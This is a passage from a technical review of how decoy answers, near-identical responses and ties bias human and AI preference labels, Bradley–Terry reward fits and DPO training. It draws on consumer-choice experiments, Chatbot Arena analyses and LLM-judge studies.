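| None | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Big, partly filled | 30.1% | 69.9% |
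| Small, partly filled | 80.1% | 19.9% |

Gains of 27 and 23 points are much larger than the average in 1982. The standardized effect sizes ($\phi$, a correlation for two-way tables) were 0.28 and 0.24. The effect also persisted when price tags were added and when the competitor stood between the target and its decoy. It was smaller on a seating chart, where the attributes were the distances to two speakers. Each seat's share rose by 18.6 points when the decoy moved from its rival's side to its own ($\phi = 0.19$).

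The experiments with visible quantities included more than 4,800 people and produced robust attraction effects. Those with qualitative attributes, such as colour and shape, included 6,005 people and produced repulsion effects. Brendl and colleagues suggest that people treat two blue shirts as examples of one category, so the flaws of the worse shirt count against the better one. They don't consider visible quantities necessary or sufficient for an attraction effect, because several causes may affect any one choice.

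Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) reports good evidence of an attraction effect in two experiments with scatterplots and an inconclusive result in a third.

*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* adds a condition about the decoy's relation to the competitor. Many earlier perceptual experiments asked people to pick the largest of three rectangles. Suppose the target is 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy 10 wide and 4 high. If width and height are compared separately, this is a proper decoy, because it is no better than the target on either dimension and is wider than the competitor. But people judging area compare a target and a competitor of 50 square units each with a decoy of 40. Both beat the decoy by the same amount, so on the pairwise account neither gains an advantage.

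The researchers therefore designed star-like shapes that made the decoy's inferiority much easier to see next to the target than next to the competitor. They first confirmed this difference with 67 students, who compared the shapes two at a time. Rectangles showed a weaker difference in the same direction. People then chose among three shapes arranged in a triangle, a layout in which earlier studies had found reversals. The stars produced an attraction effect, while the rectangles produced no overall effect. On this view, the effect depends on how people judge each pair, which an experimenter can't determine from a list of attributes.

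### From numbers to prose

Written answers don't come with quality ratings, so the failures to find decoy effects with verbal descriptions are a reason to expect weak effects among annotators. But describing options in words doesn't rule the effect out. *Ethical choice reversals* (Hao and Lewis, 2024) describes a study in which people faced ethical dilemmas that required weighing the interests of different individuals or groups. Every choice set had three options, and the researchers varied which of the two main options dominated the third.

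The first ethical scenario offered a choice of rescue plans after a disaster. It used numbers from a 1991 study of gambles and produced nearly the same pattern of choices. Later scenarios included attributes described without numbers, some of which had no agreed order from best to worst. These scenarios also produced attraction effects, but of varying size. Differences in how people ranked the descriptions explained part of the variation, since an option that is inferior in one person's ranking may not be in another's.

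This is probably the closest of these experiments to a choice between written answers, but its options were much easier to compare because each had two attributes with distinct levels. An annotator comparing whole answers has to notice the relevant differences first, and may care about several things at once.

Near-copies make some comparisons easier. In the egg example, D is similar enough to A that the missing cold water stands out. Comparing D with the longer answer B takes more effort, because the reader must weigh brevity against detail. That difference in effort could help A. If D instead told the cook to boil the egg for two minutes, it would be plainly worse than both A and B, and A would gain little from beating it. The most effective decoy in prose may therefore be an answer with a modest but visible flaw.

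Tainting could have the opposite effect. An annotator who finds a mistake in one of two similar answers may doubt the other, particularly on a subject they can't check. Brendl and colleagues found repulsion with qualitative attributes, and much of what distinguishes answers, such as tone or choice of examples, is qualitative. Length is an exception because readers can see it as a quantity. A very long third answer might make B look like a reasonable compromise between it and A, even if nobody wants to read the long one.

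Annotators who expect a reviewer to check their labels, or who must write down their reasons, are in a similar position to Simonson's students who expected to justify their choices to classmates. These annotators may be more inclined to choose an answer because it clearly beats another one on the screen. Decoys should have the largest effect where annotators have no strong preference between A and B. If annotators would otherwise split evenly, a shift of nine percentage points towards A, about the average in 1982, would make the split 59 to 41. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those labels would put A ahead by $\ln(59/41)$, or 0.36. A repulsion effect of the same size would put B ahead by the same amount.

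## Decoys in AI judging and in response labelling

Language models can also favour an option because a worse version of it is on the list. Researchers have reported this effect in choices between products and between job candidates, mostly using short descriptions like those in the consumer experiments. But no published experiment appears to have added a deliberately worse response to a set of responses and measured how people or AI judges then label the others. The argument that decoys distort training data therefore relies on tests of other kinds of choice, and on one experiment in which changing a third response sometimes reversed the order of two others.

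### Phones, frying pans and nurses

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The models chose among frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each with a price and a quality rating. The researchers wrote 432 questions with two products and 5,184 with a third, the decoy, that was inferior to one of the two, the target. They used every order of the options. The table shows the percentage-point change in the target's share of choices when the decoy was present.

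| Model | Expensive target | Cheaper target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | −15 | −17 |
| DaVinci-002, tuned | −13 | −8 |
| DaVinci-003, tuned with human feedback | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5, tuned | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral 7B | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, tuned | +24 | −3 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies biases, but their evidence is weaker for decoys than for the other two biases they tested. A model that ignored the descriptions would pick the target half the time from two products and a third of the time from three, a drop of 17 points. GPT-3's results are close to that, so the figures for its tuned versions may be higher partly because those models use the descriptions.

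Flan-T5's results have a different problem, which is that adding either decoy may have made the model more likely to choose the cheaper product. That product gained 20 points when the decoy resembled it, but the expensive product lost 18 when the decoy resembled the expensive one. Averaging the two columns cancels out such a shift. The average is +10.5 points for Mistral 7B Instruct, +3 for DaVinci-003 and +1 for Flan-T5, and it is negative for the other four models. Only Mistral 7B Instruct shows much of an attraction effect on this measure.

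Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) give clearer evidence in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a recruiter for six jobs. In the nursing example, the target has three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, while the competitor has six and three. The decoy has two and five, so it is worse than the target on both counts but has more experience of patient care than the competitor. They averaged the results over all six orders of the candidates because both models strongly favoured certain positions or letters.

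The decoy raised the target's chances of being chosen for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for all but mechanical engineer with GPT-4, and the average effect was larger with GPT-4. GPT-4 also showed an effect for mechanical engineer when the decoy had the same degree as the target.

Valkanova and Yordanov then gave the decoy every combination of qualifications. A decoy inferior to only one of the other two candidates generally helped that candidate, while a decoy inferior to both had little influence. A general preference for one candidate could not produce this pattern, so it is better evidence of a decoy effect than a rise in one target's share. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect. Warning about decoys in the prompt did not remove the bias.

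In hiring, an applicant's old CV can become a decoy by accident if it stays on file beside the current one. Applicants could also deliberately create a decoy to exploit the effect, by submitting a second, weaker CV under another name. The nearest equivalents in preference data would be an early draft shown beside the final response, or a smaller model's response shown beside a larger model's response to the same prompt, where both models are from the same family.

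In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) compared how people and language models rated the credibility of medical search results, rather than chose between them, when a decoy might influence the ratings. Across all sessions, the people showed no decoy effect. The models showed one in some conditions, more often when they worked through several queries in a session than when each prompt contained a single query. The published target and decoy figures are identical for Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, probably because of a copying error, so the comparison between models needs some caution.

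### Newer models

More recent tests still find that the other options on a list affect what models choose, but they differ on the direction of the effect. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) reports that several GPT models showed similarity, attraction, repulsion and compromise effects. The models remained sensitive to context when they were asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) used investment portfolios to test open-weight and frontier models on six conditions of rational choice, and found that the models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives.

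Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, made the most careful measurements. They tested Jev, a hosted model that assigns a probability to each option in a list, on tasks such as deciding what a bank customer is asking about. For each text, they measured the odds of the correct label against the strongest wrong one, then added a third label and measured those odds again. They also repeated identical calls because Jev's answers vary between calls.

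Adding a label similar to the wrong one moved the log-odds towards the correct label by 0.10. This is a small similarity effect; attraction would have moved the odds the other way. Adding a label similar to the correct one had no detectable effect. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered the correct label's probability only from 65.6% to 64.0%. Under Luce's rule, it would have fallen to about 49%.

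An option can affect the others even if the model almost never picks it. Jev gave unrelated labels at most 0.1% of the probability, yet adding one still moved the odds more than repeating the same call did. On the banking questions, adding a label that was not a paraphrase changed the model's top choice in 5% to 6% of cases, compared with 1% between identical calls. But none of the added labels was a decoy, meaning an inferior version of another label, and Rajput and colleagues leave decoys to future work.

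The four AI judges tested by Bakshi and colleagues also leaned towards vote splitting when a sibling model's answer was added to the choices. The added answers weren't systematically worse either, so neither study rules out an attraction effect with a proper decoy. Both suggest that a similar answer won't usually help the answer it resembles unless it is visibly worse.

Better models may not solve the problem. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) ran 140,000 product-choice trials on 12 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro. They varied the description of the shopping trip instead of adding decoys. For example, the prompt could present a purchase as a treat or as an ordinary practical choice. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the wording encouraged indulgence. The effect was largest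 when the choice was ambiguous, and neither a larger model nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced it.

### A third response in UltraFeedback

The closest test to preference labelling uses responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset that developers train on. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took sets of four of these responses, A, B, C and D. They had Llama 3 models judge A, B and C together, then A, B and D together, keeping A and B in the same positions, and counted how often the ranking of A and B reversed.

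| Judge | Changed response last | Changed response first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Zhao, Wang and Peng had already found in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) that adding or removing an irrelevant option significantly affected models' rankings. Tripathi and colleagues extend this finding to the kind of responses that enter training data. Jev was also more sensitive to a similar option at the start of the list than at the end, so an added response's position may matter as well as its content.

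These reversals are not yet evidence of decoy effects. C and D were whatever responses the dataset contained, and the researchers did not check whether A gained when the third response was a worse version of A. If reversals go in both directions equally often, they add noise to the labels without favouring either kind of answer. The published results also don't include a comparison with repeats of the same prompt. The judges were sometimes inconsistent even when comparing two responses at a time. The 8B judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8% of cases, and the 70B judge in 7.6%.

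A direct test could use almost the same setup, keeping A and B fixed but making the third response a worse version of A in one prompt and of B in the other. An attraction effect would appear as more reversals towards whichever answer had the decoy.

### How a decoy could reach a stored pair

A decoy can alter scores as well as choices and rankings. Suppose a judge scores several responses in one prompt and gives B a higher score because a poor imitation of B is next to it. If the stored scores are then used to build preference pairs, every pair that includes B will be biased.

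In threshold priming, the quality of earlier items changes the standard for later ones, which is different from a decoy effect. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) tested this by having language models score batches of documents for relevance to a search, from 0 to 3. Two batches ended with the same documents, whose true score was 2, but one began with documents worth 0 and the other with documents worth 3. The models tended to score the shared documents lower after the highly relevant ones. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) extended the design to 39 topics and batches of 8 to 16 documents, to test whether giving the model a personality would reduce the effect.

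If a bad response raises the scores of everything after it by the same amount, A and B keep their relative ranking as long as both come after it. Their ranking can change if the judge scores A before the bad response and B after it. Randomizing the presentation order would remove that bias on average, but not an attraction effect, which depends on which answer the bad response resembles.

A decoy can also affect later judgements through carry-over. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that leaving a judge's earlier score in the text it reads for a later judgement compromises its independence. Sun and colleagues found that earlier shopping decisions in the prompt shifted a model's choice on a later, neutral question. Carry-over isn't inevitable. Jev can answer several questions in one call, and adding up to 128 unrelated questions changed the average probability of the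 correct label by less than 0.0006. A decoy can't carry over if the judge receives each pair in a new prompt with no record of earlier ones.

Decoys can influence people's later choices. Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, had 100 students choose products in six categories. About half saw two options each time, and the others also saw a decoy. After an unrelated task of about five minutes, all of them chose again in the same categories, with a new option between the original two. Students who had seen decoys picked the middle option 31% of the time, compared with 47% for the others. Shen and Liu argue that people had learned from the decoys how much weight to give each attribute.

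That experiment shows that a decoy can affect choices made after it has disappeared. But because it measured a willingness to compromise, we can't conclude that the decoy's target kept its advantage. The closest case in labelling would be an annotator who judges several pairs for one prompt in succession. It is less clear that a decoy for one prompt would affect judgements about another.

### An invented example with 100 annotators

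The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 annotators see the short egg answer, A, and the fuller one, B, and split 50 to 50. The developer then adds a worse version of B:

- E: "Boil it for ten minutes, or eleven if the egg is large, then leave it in cold water for five. The cold water is an important part of the process, so don't leave it out."

E is as long as B but doesn't explain what the cold water does. With all three answers on the screen, 40 annotators choose A, 57 choose B and 3 choose E. If the developer pairs each favourite with each of the other answers, the data contain 57 records of B over A and 40 of A over B. The Bradley–Terry fit gives

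$$r_B - r_A = \ln\frac{57}{40} \approx 0.35 ,$$

although the annotators had no preference between A and B when they saw only those two. Under DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, this gap multiplies the odds of B against A by about 35.

Vote splitting would have the opposite effect. If E's three votes came entirely from B and nothing else changed, the result would be 50 for A and 47 for B, which puts A ahead by 0.06. Both effects could occur at once, and the fitted gap would then reflect only the difference between them.

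The attraction effect in the example may also be too large. The human experiments with numerical attributes often found effects this large, but Devine and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases in British grocery stores and estimated a shift of only about 1%. If B received 51 votes, A 48 and E 1, the gap would be 0.06. Even that gap would multiply the odds under DPO by about 1.8.

A full ranking removes vote splitting but not this bias. In the vote-splitting example, everyone kept the same view of A and A′ compared with B. Here, some annotators have changed their view, and the ranking accurately records what they think while E is in front of them. The 57 who choose B also rank it above A, and the 40 who choose A rank it above B. Depending on how the other three rank A and B, B wins that comparison by between 57 to 43 and 60 to 40, a log-odds lead of 0.28 to 0.41.

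The pairs that include E would usually raise B's average win rate relative to A's, because nearly everyone ranks B above E, but some annotators who like long answers may rank E above A. An inferior copy of a candidate has the same effect under the Borda count. An experiment that compares only the final rewards could therefore mistake this pool effect for an attraction effect. Counting the direct comparisons between A and B avoids this mistake.

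### When the bias cancels and when it persists

Decoys may favour short answers on some prompts and long answers on others. Suppose every choice set contains a decoy, a share $q$ of them contain a worse version of the long answer, and the rest contain a worse version of the short one. If both kinds of decoy are equally effective, the fitted lead of long answers over short ones is

$$\ln\frac{40 + 17q}{57 - 17q} .$$

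This lead is zero when $q$ is one half, because the two sets of mistaken labels cancel. When $q$ is three quarters, the lead is 0.18. Choice sets without decoys reduce the bias. If one set in ten contains a worse version of the long answer and the others contain no decoy, the lead is only about 0.03.

The cancellation applies to a reward model's general preference for one kind of answer. It doesn't correct the labels for any particular prompt. If the reward model can distinguish the prompts, it may learn to prefer long answers for some and short answers for others because of the decoys that happened to appear with each prompt.

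More data will not remove decoy effects if the sampling process keeps producing worse versions of one kind of answer. A length limit could do this by cutting off only the long answers. A pool with several sizes of one model family could also do this, where the smaller models write in the same style as the largest but make more mistakes. The largest model's answers would then often appear with decoys, while an unrelated model's answers would not.

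Repeated training could make the bias grow. If decoys help long answers, the model learns to write more long answers, including more bad ones, which could act as decoys for other long answers in the next round. Vote splitting works against whichever kind of answer is most common, so it might limit this growth. Nobody appears to have measured either effect over successive rounds of training.

### Choice blindness and corrupted labels

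*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides evidence that the way a developer collects labels can change them. It tested choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another, rather than decoys. In the human experiment, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. On four of the 20 trials, the next page presented the response the participant had rejected as the one they had selected, with a prompt to justify the choice. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

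In one case, a participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The next page showed the response they had rejected, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Other participants didn't report the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so failing to object doesn't always mean someone has forgotten or changed their preference. The rejected response also appeared alone, so participants had nothing on the page to compare it with.

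Wu also told 15 AI judges, falsely, that they had preferred the other response. Nine accepted the claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Many relied on the reasons they had written earlier. When the record contained only the choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Judges were more likely to accept the false claim when their original preference was weak. Decoys should also matter most for close comparisons, but the study does not show that the same judges would be vulnerable to both decoys and false claims.

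The last part of the study measured how many wrong labels it takes to weaken a reward model. Wu trained two models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data after reversing the labels on a random share of the 160,800 pairs, then measured the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses in a clean test set. The gap halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with two billion. Accuracy is a much less sensitive measure, since reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

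The effect of labelling errors depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Models lost nearly all of the useful signal when Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, but kept most of it when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest gaps.

The thresholds of 16% and 33% are not safe limits for decoys. In the invented example, the decoy reverses the equivalent of about 9% of the labels that compare A with B. Random errors at that rate would leave a 50–50 split unchanged, but the decoy creates a consistent preference for B.

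Testing the reward model on more labels from the same source would not reveal the problem, because those labels would have the same bias. On comparisons between A and B, a model that had learned to prefer B would agree with 59% of the labels, while one that correctly treated the two as equal would agree with only 50%.

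## Comparisons between two near-identical responses

A pair of near-identical responses can distort a Bradley–Terry fit even without a third response. Under the model, a given gap in scores always produces the same odds. But two similar responses share most of their strengths and faults, so raters choose based on the few differences, and a large majority can prefer the same response even when the gap is small.

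A is the short egg answer, and D is a vaguer one that leaves out the cold water. Annotators differ in how much they like short answers, so against the longer B, A and D each do well with some annotators and badly with others. This preference hardly matters when annotators compare A with D, and nearly all of them will prefer A.

### The decisiveness multiplier

Decisiveness is how steeply the odds between two options rise with the gap in their scores. Bakshi and colleagues derive its link to similarity from a model of judgement that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Suppose the value an annotator places on response $i$ is

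$$U_i = s_i + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is the average value and $\varepsilon_i$ is the departure from it in one judgement. The departures follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and those for $i$ and $j$ have correlation $\rho$. The difference $U_i - U_j$ then has mean $s_i - s_j$ and variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right),$$

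where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As $\rho$ rises, the shared part of the departures cancels, the denominator shrinks, and the same gap produces a more one-sided vote.

For example, suppose A and B have the same average value and D's is $0.3\sigma$ lower. Suppose also that departures for B are uncorrelated with those for the short answers, while those for A and D have a correlation of 0.9. A and B then split the votes evenly, and B beats D 58% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted only to these two results would predict that A also beats D 58% of the time, but A actually wins 75% of the time.

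Compared with pairs whose correlation is $\rho_0$, the gap counts for more by a factor of

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho}} .$$

Bakshi and colleagues put this multiplier into the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes the log-odds $k(s_i - s_j)$, with $k = 1$ for unrelated pairs. (For two options in one group, this is the nested logit with $k = 1/\lambda$.) The multiplier applies to log-odds, not percentages, so $k = 1.37$ raises a predicted 55% to 57% (log-odds from 0.20 to 0.27) and a predicted 70% to 76% (log-odds from 0.85 to 1.16).

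If every pair had its own multiplier, the data could not separate the multipliers from the scores. Bakshi and colleagues avoided this by giving one multiplier to each kind of relationship between models, and classified the models before looking at any votes.

### 1.8 million Arena votes

The main dataset contains 1,799,991 Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Two models count as related if they are versions of one model, sizes from one generation, or other models from the same lab. Dropping ties, and then pairs with fewer than 50 remaining votes, left 17 version pairs, 49 size pairs, 119 same-lab pairs and more than 2,400 unrelated pairs.

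| Votes and method | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| 2024, ties modelled as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 2024, ties counted as half a win | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| 2025, ties dropped | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| 2025, ties dropped, separate scores for 20 topics | 1.46 | 1.20 | 1.24 |

Resampling whole families of models gives 95% intervals of 1.20 to 1.76, 1.14 to 1.34 and 1.01 to 1.19 for the first row. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against shared opponents.

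A simpler check leads to the same conclusion without fitting any multipliers. For each pair, Bakshi and colleagues compared the direct log-odds with the log-odds implied by results against shared opponents. If one score per model were enough, the slope relating the two would be 1. It was 0.99 for unrelated pairs, but 1.28 for pairs of versions, 1.23 for pairs of sizes and 1.10 for pairs from one lab.

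The multipliers barely changed when the researchers gave each model a separate score for every week, and the version multiplier rose to 1.64 when they dropped each model's first four weeks. These checks matter because Arena shows new models unusually often after launch, which might have distorted the comparison. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. Restricting the votes to English, removing repeated prompts and dropping models with debatable family labels also left all three multipliers above 1.

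The 2025 data are a weaker test, with 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. The three multipliers together differ clearly from 1 ($p = 0.004$), but each individual estimate is uncertain. Combining both releases gives multipliers of 1.35, 1.25 and 1.12.

Similar wording seems to account for much of the effect. In the 2025 data, each standard deviation of similarity in wording was associated with a 12% increase in decisiveness, and once the statistical model included wording, family labels added almost nothing. In a 2024 sample with full answers, similar formatting was the best predictor, and family labels still improved the predictions. Similarity of meaning predicted less in both. This fits the idea that readers spot a difference more easily when the rest of the two responses matches, but related models also write alike for other reasons, so the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

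About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and allowing for decisiveness hardly changes the leaderboard order. The error is in the odds between related models, which plain scores put about 9% too close to even on the log-odds scale. Developers use those odds to decide whether a new version beats the old one.

### More ties, and clearer wins among the rest

Related models also tie more often. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Most of the difference remains among pairs with similar score gaps, so related models' closeness in quality doesn't fully explain it.

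How ties are treated matters most for versions, whose multiplier falls from 1.37 to 1.19 when a tie counts as half a win. Arena has a separate button for "both answers are bad", and the version multiplier was 1.43 when the researchers modelled only the plain ties. The estimates for sizes and same-lab pairs depend less on whether the model drops ties or treats them as a third outcome.

Preference datasets also differ in how they handle ties. InstructGPT dropped them, which leaves only the votes of annotators who had a preference and hides how many had none. HelpSteer3 forced a choice, which mixes both groups' votes. If 44% of annotators see no difference and pick at random, a 57–43 split among the others becomes 54–46 overall. A forced choice should therefore produce a smaller multiplier than dropping ties does, though nobody appears to have compared the two methods on the same responses.

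Developers can also keep the ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Bradley–Terry model in DPO with either of two older models that give ties their own probability. With these models, adding labelled ties to the training data for translation and summarization did not cause the performance loss seen in ordinary DPO.

### Limited attention and the opposite prediction

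It is just as natural to expect similar answers to produce weaker preferences, because people may miss a small difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log-odds of a choice as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the annotator would find after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention the comparison receives, and $\eta$ covers habits such as favouring the first answer. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the constant in DPO.) A 50–50 vote can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way few people notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small gap, and the votes alone can't tell them apart. Low attention is also expensive. When $\beta$ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to establish which answer is better.

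If $\beta$ differs between pairs, the fit can put the wrong answer first. Xing gives an example with three answers, X, Y and Z, worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the log-odds are 0.1 for X over Y, 0.1 for X over Z and 0.5 for Y over Z. The better answer wins every comparison, with 52.5%, 52.5% and 62% of the votes. But Y's average win rate is 55% and X's is 52.5%, so the fit puts Y first. The same numbers could arise if Z is a slightly worse copy of Y and voters clearly favor Y over Z. The copy then raises Y's average win rate, much as an inferior clone helps a candidate under the Borda count.

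Bakshi and colleagues argue that their results go against the attention account because it predicts less decisive votes when options are hard to tell apart. They are right if similarity makes differences harder to see, but Xing's formula doesn't specify which pairs have a high $\beta$. Two answers that match line by line might need less attention to compare than two with different structures, in which case the formula would also predict a multiplier above 1. The extra ties could come from voters who missed the difference.

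Xing also analysed 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. Cycles that no set of scores can reproduce made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was true ($p = 0.008$). This supports the claim that one score per model is not enough, but it doesn't show why. Xing notes that pooling votes from different people and prompts can also create cycles.

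### Why AI judges waver on close pairs

AI judges can be less consistent when the answers are closely matched. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from three models at a time. Its preferences across the three pairs were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts when the models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts whatever the gap. Some of the inconsistency arose because the judges favoured answers in a certain position, but some remained even where swapping the order of the answers did not change the judge's preference.

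Those models were close in quality but not necessarily alike. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the training case because one of its test sets has six answers to each question from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other has six answers from six models of different strength. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the single-model set, and even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, failed to keep a stable preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. People also found the single-model answers harder to compare, taking 10.4 minutes per comparison instead of 7.3.

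None of this contradicts the Arena result, because consistency and decisiveness are different measures. Suppose two near-copies have a score gap of 0.2 and the slope $k$ is 1.37. The better one wins 57% of the time instead of the predicted 55%, so the votes are more decisive than the scores imply. Two independent verdicts on this pair will still disagree 49% of the time, compared with 21% for an unrelated pair with a gap of 2. Near-copies usually have small gaps, so verdicts on them tend to be less consistent even with a somewhat steeper slope.

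Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, make a similar point about how researchers assess judges. They tested six small models on school texts that teachers had ranked for readability. Five of the six judges gave the same verdict after the two texts were swapped 57% to 73% of the time on the quarter of pairs with the closest teacher scores, and 90% to 97% of the time on the quarter furthest apart. Across this dataset and one of student essays, only consistency on the distant pairs clearly predicted how well a judge reproduced the human ranking. Brocai and Becker conclude that errors on close pairs matter little. That holds for ranking a varied collection, but a developer who labels pairs of samples from one model may have few distant pairs.

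Ties cause many of the contradictions. A judge may find no difference between the first and second answers or between the second and third, yet prefer the first to the third. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that most failures were of this kind. Its method reduced the failure rate of Llama 3.1 70B from 15.2% to 4.4% by using the judge's probabilities to break unclear ties. Brocai and Becker suggest that such verdicts can be reasonable, since two differences that are each too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one.

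Some AI judges separate versions more sharply than their scores imply. In addition to the three-answer test of vote splitting, Bakshi and colleagues had their four judges compare the answers in pairs. The multipliers for versions of one model were between 1.15 and 1.49, and three of the four were clearly above 1. The results for different sizes were mixed, ranging from 0.91 to 1.52. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines a "pairwise–pointwise gap", in which a judge's comparisons look decisive although its separate scores for the two answers barely differ.

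### Two samples from one model

A training pair usually consists of two samples from the same model, which are probably closer to each other than responses from any two models on Arena. But Arena scores pool votes over many prompts, and that pooling alone could produce a multiplier.

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right on every prompt, and one sibling, S, is always 0.4 points better than the other, S′. S is 1.5 points better than an outsider on half of the prompts and 1.5 points worse on the other half. Over all the prompts, S beats the outsider 50% of the time and S′ beats it 44% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, those overall rates imply that S beats S′ 56% of the time, but it actually wins 60%. The implied log-odds must therefore be multiplied by about 1.7 to match the actual log-odds, although a reward model conditioned on the prompt would need no multiplier.

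The multipliers in the Arena data remain when each model has a separate score for each of 20 topics, so broad differences in subject don't explain them, though differences between prompts within a topic still could. Bakshi and colleagues therefore treat a multiplier in reward modelling as a hypothesis.

The researchers tested it on human judgements of summaries that OpenAI released in 2020. The data include many comparisons between two samples from one model. Most summaries of a post appear in several comparisons, so the researchers could estimate the quality of each summary instead of giving every model one score. Over 177,467 comparisons, the multiplier for two samples from one model was 1.17 (interval 1.08 to 1.24), relative to comparisons between a human summary and a model's.

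That result is only weak support. Fitted separately, the training split gives 1.02 (0.94 to 1.08) and the validation splits give 1.08 (0.93 to 1.18), so neither reproduces the overall figure. Decisiveness fell as summaries became more similar in meaning, the reverse of the Arena pattern, and labellers were less confident about same-model pairs than the quality gap would predict. When the researchers ran the fit with more simulation draws, the multiplier for models from different families rose from 1.04 to 1.15, which nearly removed the contrast. In trials with a known answer, the method also made errors about half as large as the effect. Bakshi and colleagues call the test inconclusive, which seems fair.

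MultiPref, a dataset of human ratings, pairs six models in every combination by design, which avoids one weakness of Arena. The multiplier was 1.47 (interval 0.83 to 2.37) for the one pair that was two sizes of one model, and 1.11 (0.93 to 1.31) for models from the same lab. For the size pair, it was 1.81 among crowdworkers and 1.14 among experts. These results are in the same direction as Arena's, but they come from only one or two pairs of models for each relationship, and the fit excludes pairs of answers from the same model.

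If the multiplier for same-model pairs were 1.17, the error in the reward would be modest. A 60–40 vote would give a fitted gap of 0.41, compared with 0.35 on the scale used for unrelated responses. DPO applies one constant to both kinds of pair, so it would overstate the gap for same-model pairs by the same proportion.

### How DPO can lower the probability of both answers

Similar pairs cause a better-documented problem in DPO, even when the labels are correct. The DPO loss depends only on the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, so it can improve while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected one falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-2 Medium,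 a small model, was trained for 1,000 passes through 100 pairs. The average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for the chosen responses and from −259 to −437 for the rejected ones.

The gradient explains how this happens. Write $g^+$ for the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the chosen response's log-probability fastest, and $g^-$ for the same direction for the rejected one. The form of the DPO gradient set out in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) means that a training step moves the parameters along $g^+ - g^-$. For a small step, the changes in log-probability are then proportional to

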